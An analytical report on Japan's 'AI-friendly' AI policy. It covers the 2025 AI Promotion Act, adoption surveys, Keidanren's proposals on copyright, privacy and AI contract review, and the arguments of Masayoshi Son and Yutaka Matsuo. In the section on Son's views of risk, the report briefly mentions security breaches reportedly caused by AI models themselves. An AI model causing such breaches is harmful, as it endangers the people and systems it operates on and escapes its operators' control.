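# Keidanren, SoftBank and Yutaka Matsuo on AI-friendly policy in Japan

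## What is "AI-friendly" policy, and who are its three backers?

"AI-friendly" policy is the Japanese government's attempt to make Japan the world's easiest place to develop and use artificial intelligence. It relies on public support for research and computing, early use of AI by the ministries themselves, and voluntary guidelines for companies where other governments have chosen binding rules. Japan's first AI law, the AI Promotion Act of May 2025 (the Act), gave the policy a statutory basis. The governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) coined the slogan. Since 2023, three backers outside the party, in very different positions, have also urged Japan to move faster on AI.

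Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, represents more than a thousand large companies, along with industry associations and regional business groups. Some of its members sell AI, but many more would be customers for it. Committees of executives from member companies draft proposals with help from a permanent secretariat. The federation then publishes the proposals and takes them to ministers and the governing party.

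Masayoshi Son founded SoftBank in 1981 as a software distributor. He now runs SoftBank Group, an investment company that controls the chip designer Arm and holds a large stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The group's Japanese telecoms business, SoftBank Corp., builds data centres and sells AI services. Son speaks mostly to company managers and urges them to adopt AI.

Yutaka Matsuo is a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo who works on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. Since May 2023 he has chaired the AI Strategy Council, the expert body that advises the government on AI. He also chaired the study group that developed the basis for the Act, and since September 2025 he has chaired the AI Strategy Expert Panel, which advises on policy under the Act.

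Two of the three backers, SoftBank and Matsuo, appear in the documents behind the "AI-friendly" slogan. An annex to the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), the party's second white paper on AI, lists 33 meetings that its AI project team held between April 2023 and March 2024. SoftBank spoke about building AI models in November 2023, in the same session as the telecoms company NTT. Matsuo came twice, once to discuss where Japan could win and once, with the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, to discuss government policy on advanced AI. Keidanren is not listed under its own name, though NEC, Panasonic and Fujitsu are. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon are also listed, which is a reason to treat an appearance only as evidence of access.

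### The slogan

The white paper, dated 11 April 2024, has the slogan "toward the world's most AI-friendly country" in its subtitle. The party defined this as the country with the best understanding of AI, where people can most easily research, develop and deploy it.

"AI-friendly" policy still includes some regulation. The Liberal Democratic Party made soft law, meaning guidelines and voluntary codes, its default, arguing that rigid rules would lag behind a fast-changing technology. But it also asked for a minimum of hard law, meaning binding rules with penalties, for AI models that carry extremely large risks. Members of a working group had already drafted a "Responsible AI Promotion Basic Act" for that purpose. The party argued that discipline and innovation need not conflict, since people adopt a technology more readily in an environment they consider safe.

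Japan has also favoured soft law internationally. In 2023, as chair of the G7, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced voluntary guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Each country may implement these through legislation or self-regulation, and Japan chose guidelines.

Ministers then adopted the slogan as the aim of AI policy, but their version, "the country where it is easiest to develop and use AI", leaves out the Liberal Democratic Party's point about understanding. By May 2026 the party had a new goal, an "AI-driven nation". Its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) describes the "AI-friendly" years as a success, but concludes that the same approach is not enough now that AI agents carry out whole tasks unaided. It proposes replacing the argument over more or less regulation with what it calls "designing trust". The government has kept the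 old slogan, which is still a heading in the Cabinet Office's July slides, *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026).

### What the Act does

Parliament passed the Act on 28 May 2025. Most of it took effect on 4 June, and the chapters on the national plan and the new headquarters followed on 1 September. Japanese lawyers class it as a fundamental law, a type of statute that sets principles and assigns tasks, mostly to the government, and leaves the detail for later. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), notes that the Act defines AI broadly, as technologies that artificially replicate human abilities such as cognition, inference and judgement, and the systems that use them.

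Four principles run through it, in the summary given by CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action*, from a Washington think tank:

- Japan should strengthen its research capability and its international competitiveness.
- It should promote AI systematically at every stage, from basic research to everyday use.
- It should ensure transparency about the risks.
- It should take a leading part in international cooperation.

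To carry this out, the Act creates the AI Strategic Headquarters. The prime minister leads it, and its members include every cabinet minister. The Headquarters drafts an AI Basic Plan setting out what the government will do, and the Cabinet adopts it. The first plan dates from December 2025 and the second from July 2026. The Act also requires the government to share data centres and datasets, train specialists, and write guidelines in line with international norms.

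The law requires little of companies. Only Article 7 of its 28 articles really addresses them, according to *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a briefing by the law firm One Asia Lawyers. The article encourages businesses to use AI actively to make their work more efficient and create new industries, and it directs them to cooperate with government measures. The Cabinet Office's summary uses the words "must cooperate", but CSIS and FPF both class the duty as non-binding, and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

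Article 16 is somewhat stronger. It lets the government investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and then give companies guidance, advice and information. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a legal guide, adds that the government may publish relevant information. FPF is more cautious, citing Japanese press reports that officials could probably name offending firms in serious cases. Being named could hurt companies in Japan, where firms guard their reputations closely, but it is much less clear that it would influence a foreign developer with few Japanese customers to lose. The Liberal Democratic Party now wants the Cabinet Office to examine penalties for bad-faith operators who ignore requests under this article.

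A company that breaches privacy, copyright or product-safety law in Japan by using AI still faces the penalties in those laws. CSIS explains that an EU provider of high-risk AI can break the law just by skipping a required process such as risk management, whereas Japanese authorities generally act only after a harmful outcome. EU fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. South Korea's AI law, passed in December 2024, caps fines at about $21,000.

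### The figures behind the bill

The government argued for the bill in a one-page Cabinet Office summary, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, saying that Japan had fallen behind and that the public was uneasy.

On the first point, it cited Stanford University's AI Index for 2024, which put private AI investment in Japan in 2023 at about $0.7 billion, twelfth in the world, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States. It also cited a fiscal 2023 survey from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' 2024 white paper. In that survey, 9% of individuals in Japan used generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), compared with 56% in China, and 47% of Japanese firms used it at work, compared with 85% in the United States.

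The evidence of unease came from *Trust in AI*, a 2023 study by the consultancy KPMG. Only 13% of Japanese respondents thought that existing rules and laws made AI safe to use, compared with 30% in the United States, 39% in Germany and 74% in China. About 77% thought AI needed regulation, the highest share of the four countries. The Cabinet Office concluded that Japan needed a new law that would both promote innovation and deal with risk.

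The adoption figures aged fast. The ministry has repeated its survey twice:

| Share using generative AI (%) | Japan | US | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, fiscal 2023 | 9.1 | 46.3 | 34.6 | 56.3 |
| Individuals, fiscal 2024 | 26.7 | 68.8 | 59.2 | 81.2 |
| Individuals, fiscal 2025 | 58.8 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 93.6 |
| Firms, fiscal 2023 | 46.8 | 84.7 | 72.7 | 84.4 |
| Firms, fiscal 2024 | 55.2 | 90.6 | 90.3 | 95.8 |
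| Firms, fiscal 2025 | 86.4 | 90.9 | 91.6 | 98.1 |

In the newest rows, the figures for individuals count anyone who has ever tried a generative AI service. The latest survey included teenagers for the first time. Among people aged 20 and over, the group comparable with earlier surveys, the Japanese figure is 52.2%, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *個人におけるAI利用* (2026). The figure for firms leaves out respondents who did not know their employer's policy on AI, 7.4% of the Japanese sample. If all of them work for firms that do not use AI, the true share is nearer 80%.

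The ministry also draws its respondents from online survey panels, as *生成AI利用者この1年で倍増 中国、米国、ドイツとの差依然大* (2026) reports, and people on such panels are presumably more comfortable with technology than average. Microsoft, which estimates use across the whole population, put Japan at just 22.5% in the first quarter of 2026, 48th in the world. It put China even lower, at 16.4%, which is odd given the ministry's figure of 93.6%. The Cabinet Office prints both sets of figures. Their levels differ widely, but both show Japanese use growing quickly, and Microsoft's show Japan with the third-fastest growth of any country.

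The Act can't have had much to do with the first part of this rise, because individual use had almost tripled by the fiscal 2024 survey, and that fiscal year ended two months before the Act passed. The latest survey took place in January and February 2026, when the Act had been fully in force for about five months and the first Basic Plan was weeks old. A signal of government support may have encouraged some firms, but these surveys can't separate that from the effect of better and cheaper products.

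### What was holding firms back

Japan had no AI law in 2023, so AI-specific regulation cannot explain that year's low figures. Strict laws also do not seem to keep firms elsewhere from using AI. The EU's AI Act began to apply in stages in 2025, and German firms still report more use than Japanese ones.

The 2024 white paper listed the difficulties for organisations in Japan: they did not know what AI could do for them, had nobody to introduce it, worried about risks and about breaching regulations, and found the available services inadequate. Only the worry about breaching regulations concerns the law. Watanabe (2025), in *AIの現状と課題*, a talk giving his personal view, blamed unclear benefits, fear of malfunction, and a shortage of IT staff at the organisations that would use AI, since Japanese companies mostly contract out their software development.

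The newest company survey, in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *企業等におけるAI利用の進展* (2026), asked firms what risks they perceived, not why they held back. In Japan, 46.4% cited leaks of internal information, 35.3% inaccurate output, and 31.3% infringement of copyright or similar rights. Japanese firms worried more about leaks than firms in the other three countries did, and less about accuracy and copyright, although 16.5% of Japanese respondents had no opinion, which lowers all of Japan's figures. Only 3.5% of Japanese firms prohibited generative AI, against 9.1% of American ones. Japanese firms were more often undecided than those in the other countries, with a fifth having no clear policy on AI, including nearly a third of small and medium-sized firms.

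Legal uncertainty exists, mostly in older laws. Many Japanese rules used to require a human to carry out inspections in person. CSIS reports that by the end of May 2025 the government had revised 7,983 of the 8,162 provisions it had marked for change, so that in principle a machine may now do the work. The revised rules do not specify what kind of AI system is good enough or who is liable when it fails, and CSIS expects companies to hesitate until both are clear. More detailed rules would help with this. The case for deregulation is stronger on personal data, where the privacy regulator has been considering whether to drop the consent requirement for low-risk uses such as AI development.

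The government also gave the public's distrust of AI as a reason for legislating. One version of the argument is that people who do not trust AI will not use it, so rules that build trust will raise adoption. There is little evidence for this. Among Japanese people who had never used a text-generating service, 42.4% told the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications that they did not need it, and 38.8% that they did not know how to use it. Only 10.4% mentioned leaks, security or safety, about half the American share. Use also multiplied without any new binding rules.

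The other version does not depend on adoption. People may want protection from a technology they use every day, and Japanese opinion seems to fit this pattern. Between the last two surveys, use more than doubled, and the share of respondents who saw a risk rose for every danger the ministry asked about in both years, from convincing fakes to criminal misuse. *10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成AI調査* (2026) reports a separate survey of users in February 2026, in which more than half trusted generative AI, while about 60% feared false information and a similar share feared for their privacy. If familiarity were going to end the demand for regulation, signs of that should have begun to appear in surveys like these.

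## What has Keidanren asked for since 2023?

Keidanren's AI proposals have become narrower and more practical. In 2023 it wanted the government to organise, fund and promote AI across the economy. By January 2026 it was asking the Justice Ministry to change how it interprets one article of the law on lawyers.

The series goes back to Keidanren's *AI Utilization Strategy* (2019), which set out how companies, individuals and public systems should become "AI-ready". Keidanren still relies on the strategy's five principles, which include diversity, trustworthy quality and public understanding of AI.

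ChatGPT prompted a Keidanren task force to publish a short update in June 2023, *Using AI to Realize Society 5.0 for SDGs* (2023). The title refers to the federation's vision of a digital society that leaves no one behind. The task force asked for a "command center" in government and one national strategy for AI, other digital technologies and data. It also said companies should move from "AI-ready" to "AI-powered", meaning that the whole organisation routinely uses AI.

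The task force also wanted Japan to build its own AI. Most generative models were trained mainly on English data, and the task force considered dependence on them a risk to economic security. It also doubted that a country unable to build models could lead in writing international rules. It admitted that Japan lagged far behind in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other products run on, but thought Japan had an advantage in fields such as image recognition.

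### The October 2023 strategy

Keidanren made its full case four months later, in *AI Utilization Strategy II* (2023). The paper starts from the premise that technical progress is irreversible, so stopping the development or use of AI is "not a realistic option", despite people's fears. It argues that Japan should therefore use AI early and widely, which would also help the country influence international rules.

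The premise is plausible for Japan acting alone, since foreign developers would carry on without Japan. But it doesn't determine how fast Japan should move or which uses to allow. Keidanren seems to recognise this, because much of its strategy covers risks and restrictions.

Its requests to government start with the command centre again. Keidanren wanted a strategy imposed from the top, and warned against a superficial one that merely collected the ministries' existing short-term projects. The other requests concern what developers need:

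- **Computing power.** The government should back urgent efforts to buy GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, and step in if suppliers favour other customers. It should also fund supercomputers, consider moving production of key components to Japan, and explore the use of domestic cloud services.
- **Data.** Companies and public bodies should pool non-personal data first, because sharing it raises fewer problems. For personal data, Keidanren suggested secure computing, which protects the data during analysis. It also wanted a large Japanese-language database that combined material from public research institutes and companies.
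- **Models.** Japan should build models that respect intellectual property, pay those who supply data, and allow the deletion of specific data after training. Some should draw on data from other countries where Japanese companies do business. Keidanren also warned against spending everything on generative AI at the expense of basic research.

Keidanren attached no budget, number of chips or deadline to any of these requests. That makes it hard to judge whether the government has met them, since almost any increase in public support would count as progress.

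Keidanren wanted AI developers, companies that build services on their models, and users each to have defined responsibilities. It preferred not to rely on legislation alone, and listed voluntary efforts, social norms, market pressure and soft law as alternatives. It also asked for specific, predictable government guidelines. This fits its membership, which is largely made up of AI users who have reason to hesitate when rules are unclear.

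Keidanren also wanted Japan's rules to stay consistent with those abroad, but warned that some countries might restrict AI too much. It asked the government to resist foreign governments that demand Japanese data, algorithms or models to force technology transfer.

### The limits Keidanren accepts

In the strategy, Keidanren accepts regulation of AI that affects human life, human rights, society "or other fundamental matters", but says other uses should not be excessively restricted. It names no specific uses in either category, and "society" could cover a great deal. It also doesn't say whether this regulation should carry penalties. Both supporters and opponents of strict rules for AI in hiring or policing could therefore endorse this position.

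Keidanren was more definite about market power. It wanted safeguards against abuse of a superior bargaining position if one company or a small group came to dominate AI development or the platforms that deliver it. The public interest in competition coincides with the interest of Keidanren's members as customers, since many of them could come to depend on a few foreign suppliers.

Keidanren also urged caution in schools, because it worried that AI could weaken children's thinking and dull their sensibility. It called for agreement on when schools should encourage AI and when they should curb it, taking account of children's abilities. It wanted pupils to learn to judge for themselves whether an AI's output is accurate, not to avoid AI altogether. It also wanted basic ethics and technical knowledge in the curriculum at every stage.

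### Copyright

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets developers train AI on copyrighted works without the owners' permission, as long as they use them for data analysis and not to enjoy what the works express. They need permission if the use "would unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". A large part of the dispute is over how much that exception covers.

Creators object that the rule lets companies copy their work without asking or paying, and that the resulting model may compete with them. An illustrator whose pictures are used to train an image generator can lose commissions to it even if it never reproduces them.

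In 2023, Keidanren asked the government to clarify when Article 30-4 applies to generative AI and to supply more examples. It did not ask for the article's repeal or for a wider exemption. Keidanren said that if the government let copyright owners opt out of training, this should not place excessive burdens on the businesses using the works. It also wanted clearer tests for when an AI's output is too similar to an existing work, or depends on one, so that users could avoid infringing by accident.

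At the same time, Keidanren wanted rights holders to receive a share of the profits that reflects how developers use their work. Its reasons were economic as well as moral. It counts games, anime and manga among Japan's main strengths, and feared that without profit-sharing, uncontrolled use of Japanese content would reduce the country's income and competitiveness.

It is unclear who would pay, because Keidanren wanted to spare users the risk of infringement without leaving service providers to bear all of it, and it also opposed excessive burdens on developers. Paying creators according to use would also require establishing which works went into a model and how much each contributed. Keidanren acknowledged "technological limitations" here but proposed no method, so its promise to creators is much vaguer than its requests on behalf of companies.

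The government has since explored a non-binding code for AI companies. In January 2026, its intellectual property secretariat was consulting on a draft covering transparency and intellectual property, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of a hearing that month. Companies would either follow each principle or explain why they did not, which could give creators more information without requiring companies to follow every principle.

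### From strategy to specific rules

Keidanren then included AI in its general economic programme. According to Keidanren's summary, its April 2024 industrial strategy proposal listed AI and robots as a candidate for priority support. *FUTURE DESIGN 2040*, its long-term vision published in December 2024, repeated the call for an AI-powered society under the principle of "human-centric AI".

In its regulatory reform requests of September 2025, Keidanren argued that companies need new technology to make up for Japan's shrinking working-age population, and that regulation must not get in the way. One of the requests concerned AI that revises contracts. In January 2026, Keidanren took that request to a working group of the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council, which advises the government on which rules to change.

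### Letting AI revise contracts

Article 72 of the Attorney Act makes it a crime for anyone but lawyers and their firms to handle legal affairs for payment as a business. The Justice Ministry's *弁護士法72条とAIリーガルテックサービス* (2026) cites the Supreme Court's 1971 explanation that the article exists to stop unqualified people from meddling in other people's legal cases for profit. Kyoko Ishida, a Waseda University professor who studies the legal profession, told the hearing that the wording has barely changed since 1933.

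The ministry had already tried to explain how the article applies to software in *ＡＩ等を用いた契約書等関連業務支援サービスの提供と弁護士法第72条との関係について* (2023). After that guideline, services that compare a contract with a template became more common. Under the guideline, however, a service that rewrites a contract in light of the particular deal and its background might break the law, and Keidanren complained that nobody offered one as a result.

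Keidanren's main example came from a company in the NTT group, where twenty legal staff spend 8,000 hours a year reviewing 4,000 contracts. Keidanren estimated that AI would save at least 4,000 of those hours, equal to the work of two full-time employees. A written version of the request, which the Cabinet Office published with the ministry's reply, put the expected saving at 60–70% of the work of revising and reviewing contracts.

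These are forecasts, not trial results. Keidanren also extended the example to the whole country by assuming that AI could take over a tenth of the working time of some 50,000 corporate legal staff. It called this a "bold estimate", which is fair, since one company's figures are weak evidence about thousands of others. When a member of the working group asked the association of legal AI companies for its own numbers, the association's representative said the effect was large but hard to quantify.

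Part of the labour shortage reflects how companies choose to spend their money. Another member, who teaches at a law school, asked why companies didn't hire more of its graduates. The NTT manager presenting the example replied that staff were scarce everywhere, and that companies tend to put people where they expect future revenue, which legal departments don't directly bring in. AI may still be the better way to cover the shortage, but the case for it then depends on cost as well as demography.

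In return, Keidanren suggested that the law could require companies to set up proper arrangements for judging the AI's output, and require lawyers to supervise the development of the services. Companies would be responsible for how they used the results, and legal staff would make the final check. Keidanren thought the AI was best suited to routine work whose legal risks are easy to judge, such as first checks of contracts, reviews of advertising and searches of legal literature.

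Keidanren's best argument was that legal risk deters companies from offering specialist tools, while general chatbots will draft a contract for anyone who asks, with no assurance of quality. Ishida's research supports part of this. Some small firms told her group that they used general-purpose AI for contracts without any training and without recognising this as legal work. She also doubted that prosecutors would ever take a technology company to court under Article 72. If she is right, the threat of prosecution mainly holds back cautious companies, which are probably the most likely to build a careful product.

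### The objections and the outcome

An in-house lawyers' association spoke at the hearing and favoured the change, as did the legal AI companies, which had an obvious commercial interest. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations did not speak. The Justice Ministry supported legal AI in general but worried about leaks of confidential information, invented legal information, and advice that no lawyer had properly supervised. Kentaro Kawabe, a council member, agreed that invented answers were a serious problem but urged the ministry to "Just Do It", preferably by June.

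The ministry set up a task force in March, after the council had called for a review in an interim report. On 21 August 2026 it published a new guideline, which largely grants Keidanren's request for business users. The Justice Ministry's reasoning runs as follows:

1. The provider of a service designed to give legal help may count as the one doing the legal work, even though a customer types the instructions.
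2. Article 72 applies only where a legal dispute exists or is almost unavoidable. Most ordinary contract work falls outside it.
3. A provider therefore stays within the law, in general, if it neither designs its service for disputes nor gives it features meant for them, and takes measures against misuse.
4. The provider may still break the law if it knows that customers are using the service in disputes and lets them continue.

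The guideline covers drafting and reviewing documents, legal research, compliance work, restructuring and support for shareholders' meetings, among other tasks. A service built to write court filings or settlement agreements without a lawyer would still risk breaking the law. Because Article 72 is a criminal provision, the courts make the final decision on whether a service violates it.

Legal practitioners had wanted stricter limits. During the drafting, some argued that providers could at least block requests for documents with no use outside court, such as complaints and written answers, and that cost was no excuse for failing to. Providers replied that filters would block legitimate work and that users could easily get around them. The ministry sided with the providers for now and let them decide whether to set such limits. The practitioners' proposal was narrow enough to avoid much of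 the objection about legitimate work, but a user could still ask for the same text under another title.

On one point, the ministry asked less of companies than Keidanren had proposed. Keidanren had suggested requiring lawyers to supervise development, while the ministry calls their substantial involvement "desirable". Providers still have a legal reason to follow the ministry's recommendations, because taking measures against misuse would help them show that they had not knowingly accepted misuse.

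More rules may follow. The Justice Ministry plans to set up an expert panel by March 2027 and have it report in fiscal 2027, according to its roadmap. Jiji Press' *Japan Compiles New Guidelines on AI Use in Legal Biz* gives fiscal 2028 as the earliest date for new rules to take effect. The Regulatory Reform Promotion Council has also begun another round of work on obstacles to AI and self-driving vehicles, with recommendations due around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*.

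### Fines for privacy breaches

Keidanren's acceptance of regulation in principle is easier to test on privacy, where the government has considered introducing administrative fines, which a regulator can impose without a criminal trial. The personal information law requires a review every three years. The latest began in November 2023, and a study group reported on proposals that included the fines in December 2024.

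Keidanren and seven other business groups had criticized the review well before that report, in *個人情報保護法の3年ごと見直しに対する意見* (2024), published in April 2024. They said they feared a cycle in which the government added new rules before it had properly assessed the old ones, while companies were too busy complying to use their data. They asked the government not to revise the law mechanically every three years. They also asked the regulator to sort out a confusing set of overlapping categories, including "personal information", "personal data" and "personal-related information".

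A year later Keidanren welcomed the regulator's decision, made partly at Keidanren's request, to consider the use of data as well as its protection. It said the debate had finally reached the starting line, 17 months into the review. It also objected that the regulator was leaving most of the practical detail to later rules, and asked it not to burden businesses excessively. Consumer groups and the Japan Federation of Bar Associations also submitted opinions to the review, according to a government digest. The revision then stalled amid business opposition, the Japan Times reported in July 2025.

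In these papers, Keidanren asks for lighter obligations and a slower pace of new regulation. That doesn't mean it opposes every fine. Its complaint about unclear categories is relevant to fines, because a company that can't tell which rules apply to its data could be fined for an honest mistake. That is a reason to write clearer rules, or to keep fines for serious and deliberate breaches, but not a reason to spare a company that knowingly sells people's data.

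## What do Masayoshi Son and Yutaka Matsuo argue?

Masayoshi Son directs his arguments mostly at company managers, rather than at ministries as Keidanren does. He argues that AI will soon far exceed human intelligence, so firms that refuse to use it will fall behind. Yutaka Matsuo makes the more modest argument that because Japan lags in digital technology, it has more to gain from AI than countries that are ahead.

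### Son's appeal to Japanese companies

On 4 October 2023, Son spoke at SoftBank World, SoftBank's annual event for corporate customers in Japan. He complained that more than 70% of Japanese companies had banned generative AI or were considering a ban, The Japan Times reported. He said Japan had largely missed the early growth of the internet and must not lose another three decades. According to an Associated Press report in Quartz, he told companies to "wake up" and not to hold back for fear of data leaks. Fortune's *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023) reports that he also compared banning AI to telling people not to drive or use electricity, and asked the audience whether they wanted to be goldfish.

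Son had a point about bans, which stop harmless uses along with dangerous ones. Employees who paste customer files into a public chatbot risk leaking them, but a firm can deal with that by limiting what staff may enter or using a service that keeps the data private. His 70% figure is less useful because it combines firms that had banned AI with firms that were only considering a ban. By early 2026, the government's survey found few outright bans.

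He was still making this appeal in July 2026, when he told executives in Tokyo that people who refuse to evolve "are closing down their world" (Ono, 2026, *Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward*). He has also argued that AI robots could help Japan because its population is ageing, labour is short, and farmers struggle to find successors (quoted in Constellation Research, *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son*).

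### His forecasts

Son's appeals rest on a series of very large predictions:

- **October 2023:** AI will be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity combined. The Associated Press reported that he expected this within ten years, while Fortune gave the date as 2030.
- **June 2024:** Artificial superintelligence will be 10,000 times smarter than a human, and Son was born to create it, according to Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*.
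- **July 2026:** By 2040, AI-related industries will account for about 20% of the world's GDP, and AI will need almost $5 trillion of investment a year. There will also be 100 trillion AI agents making their own decisions, according to The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*.

None of these deadlines has passed, but Son has been right about the direction, and more right than many people who thought him eccentric in 2023. AI now solves famous open problems in mathematics and often completes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Son's enthusiasm has held up better than the view of one scientist quoted in Fortune's 2023 article, who thought it unlikely that AI would reach human-level intelligence "anytime soon".

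Son's numbers are much harder to defend. There is no agreed unit for measuring whether AI is ten times as intelligent as humanity. If intelligence simply added up across eight billion people, the 2023 forecast would mean a machine 80 billion times as intelligent as one person, far above his later figure of 10,000 times. He presumably means neither figure literally. The Next Web points out that he offered no model for the 2040 forecasts either.

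A company doesn't need these forecasts to decide whether to use AI. To check contracts with AI, for example, it needs to know whether today's tools are accurate enough and save money. A better argument for starting early is that staff take time to learn the tools and firms take time to reorganise their data, so a late starter can't catch up just by buying the newest model.

### What Son says about risk and rules

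If Son is right about superintelligence, his forecasts are also a reason to worry about it. In December 2025 he told South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, that humans would be like goldfish compared with AI, and that AI would treat people roughly as people treat pets and would have no need to eat them. Lee laughed and said he was "a bit concerned now", according to SpaceDaily's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025). The comparison isn't very reassuring, since a pet has no say in how its owner treats it. Son's remark about eating people also doesn't address the usual worry about superintelligence, which is that it might harm people while pursuing some other goal.

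In *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, Son (2026) told shareholders in June that superintelligence would be a tool and a partner, and must operate in harmony with human reason and morality. He did not explain how anyone would ensure this. Three weeks later, he predicted an "agent-centric world" in which humans would no longer be the highest form of life, and said nobody could stop it. It is hard to see how superintelligence would remain a tool for humans if it had replaced them in that position.

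Son was more cautious in Kyoto on 4 October 2026, when he said that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous" and that countries must build trust to control the threat. Constantin (2026) notes in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"* that Bloomberg called the remark uncharacteristic and connected it with recent security breaches by AI models. But Son's warning was about misuse by people, which is only part of the problem if models themselves cause breaches.

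Later that month, nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026) summarised an interview in which Son wanted AI development to speed up, with "good" AI agents and rules like those for cars to manage the risks. The summary seems to mix in another speaker's remarks, so it is weak evidence of his exact position. If he does want rules like those for cars, they would go well beyond the AI Promotion Act, which has no penalties. Drivers need licences, cars must pass inspections, and dangerous driving can lead to prison.

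These remarks are the closest Son comes to asking governments for anything. In his reported speeches, he urges companies to adopt AI but doesn't ask Japan for a particular law, subsidy or exemption. SoftBank does engage with government, however. It briefed the Liberal Democratic Party's AI team in 2023, and its data-centre project in Ohio is a public-private partnership.

### What SoftBank stands to gain

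SoftBank has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI and owns roughly 13% of it, according to Constantin. SoftBank completed its latest $30 billion investment in October 2026, funding the last $10 billion with a record sale of high-yield bonds, which investors consider riskier.

The OpenAI stake now dominates SoftBank's results. SoftBank Group's *第46回定時株主総会招集ご通知* (2026), the notice for its annual shareholders' meeting, reports a gain of ¥6.73 trillion on OpenAI in the year to March 2026, more than the group's pre-tax profit of ¥6.13 trillion. The gain reflects a higher valuation of OpenAI, so it could reverse. Son owns 1.7 billion SoftBank shares, about 30% of those that receive a dividend. They were worth about ¥11 trillion at the group's market value in June 2026.

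SoftBank also has interests in most of what AI needs:

- **Services in Japan.** SB OAI Japan, a joint venture with OpenAI, began in November 2025. It offers companies an AI system called Crystal Intelligence.
- **Chips.** SoftBank controls Arm, which announced its own processor in March 2026, and bought the American chip designer Ampere for $6.5 billion.
- **Data centres and power.** It plans a 10-gigawatt data centre in Ohio, with power generation to match, and 5 gigawatts of data centres in France. In Japan, it was considering an investment in Tokyo Electric Power in June 2026, according to Seo (2026), in *Son Masayoshi says there is no time to retire*.
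- **Robots.** It has agreed to buy the robotics business of the Swiss engineering company ABB for about $5.4 billion and expects to complete the purchase in late 2026.

The joint venture matters most for Son's appeals in Japan, because the companies he urges to adopt AI are its intended customers. SoftBank Group's *A Special Session with Masayoshi Son and Sam Altman* (2025) records a July 2025 session at SoftBank World that Son shared with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

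Son urged companies to adopt AI before SoftBank began investing in OpenAI in 2024, but he already had a commercial interest in 2023. SoftBank had just listed Arm on the stock market, and he told his audience that Arm would be key to AI. His willingness to bet so much money suggests he believes what he says. It is weaker evidence that he is right, since he also bet heavily on the office-sharing company WeWork, which failed.

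Son's aims also conflict with Keidanren's wish for safeguards in case a few companies came to dominate AI. Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top 'artificial super intelligence' platform provider* (2025) reports that Son wants SoftBank to be the leading platform for superintelligence, and that he has compared this with the positions of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, where the winner takes most of the market.

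### Matsuo's case for catching up

Matsuo bases his argument on existing AI rather than superintelligence. At an April 2024 roundtable published by the Japan Economic Foundation, the moderator asked about the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Matsuo said this wasn't necessarily a good place to start, and turned to the many industries where existing generative AI could raise productivity.

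He called Japan "completely behind the rest of the world in the digital field". Most of the software people in Japan use comes from abroad, he said, and AI is another digital technology in which foreign companies start out strong. He thought a country in this position should keep making the best moves available and wait for an opportunity.

By 2025 he was presenting the lag as an opportunity in itself. Matsuo's slides of 17 April 2025, which the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published, estimate each country's room for digital improvement by multiplying its GDP by the share of its firms that have not yet undertaken digital transformation:

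| Country | GDP ($ trillion) | Firms yet to transform | Room for improvement ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 28.0 | 21% | 6.0 |
| China | 18.6 | 19% | 3.6 |
| Japan | 4.3 | 52% | 2.2 |
| India | 3.9 | 22% | 0.9 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 12% | 0.6 |

Japan's economy is about 15% the size of America's, but on this measure it has 37% as much room for improvement. It has four times as much room as Germany's, which is slightly larger.

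These figures show where Japan is unusual, but they aren't forecasts of what AI would add. Firms that have not digitalised may be smaller than average, in which case they produce much less than 52% of Japan's GDP. They may also gain less from AI, because it works best with digital records and staff who can maintain the systems. Whatever stopped them from digitalising could also stop them from adopting AI.

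Matsuo repeated the argument at a meeting of the AI Strategy Council on 2 June 2025, days after the Act passed. According to the minutes from Japan's Cabinet Office, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), he said he had told the lower house the same thing as an expert witness. He said AI could, for example, improve medical care while reducing the burden on its staff, make government paperwork more efficient, and help build better robots. He also wanted universities and technical colleges to train more specialists, and new companies to develop AI in Japan, so that the country would spend less on foreign digital services.

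His plan for smaller firms is more concrete. His slides propose that regional companies hire local start-ups to adapt AI for them, because large IT suppliers in Tokyo are expensive and many of these companies find it hard to install new systems themselves. Each job might cost from a few hundred thousand yen to 20 million yen. The start-ups would grow into listed companies while keeping their headquarters in the region. The plan directly addresses the shortage of IT staff, but it depends on finding enough capable start-ups outside the big cities.

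Matsuo's laboratory would probably also benefit from a policy of training more people and funding more AI companies. In April 2025 it had 35 associated start-ups and about 25 joint research projects under way with companies, and it taught more than 27,000 students in fiscal 2024. But one would expect an academic who works on AI to recommend such a policy anyway.

### Does a labour shortage make AI easier to accept?

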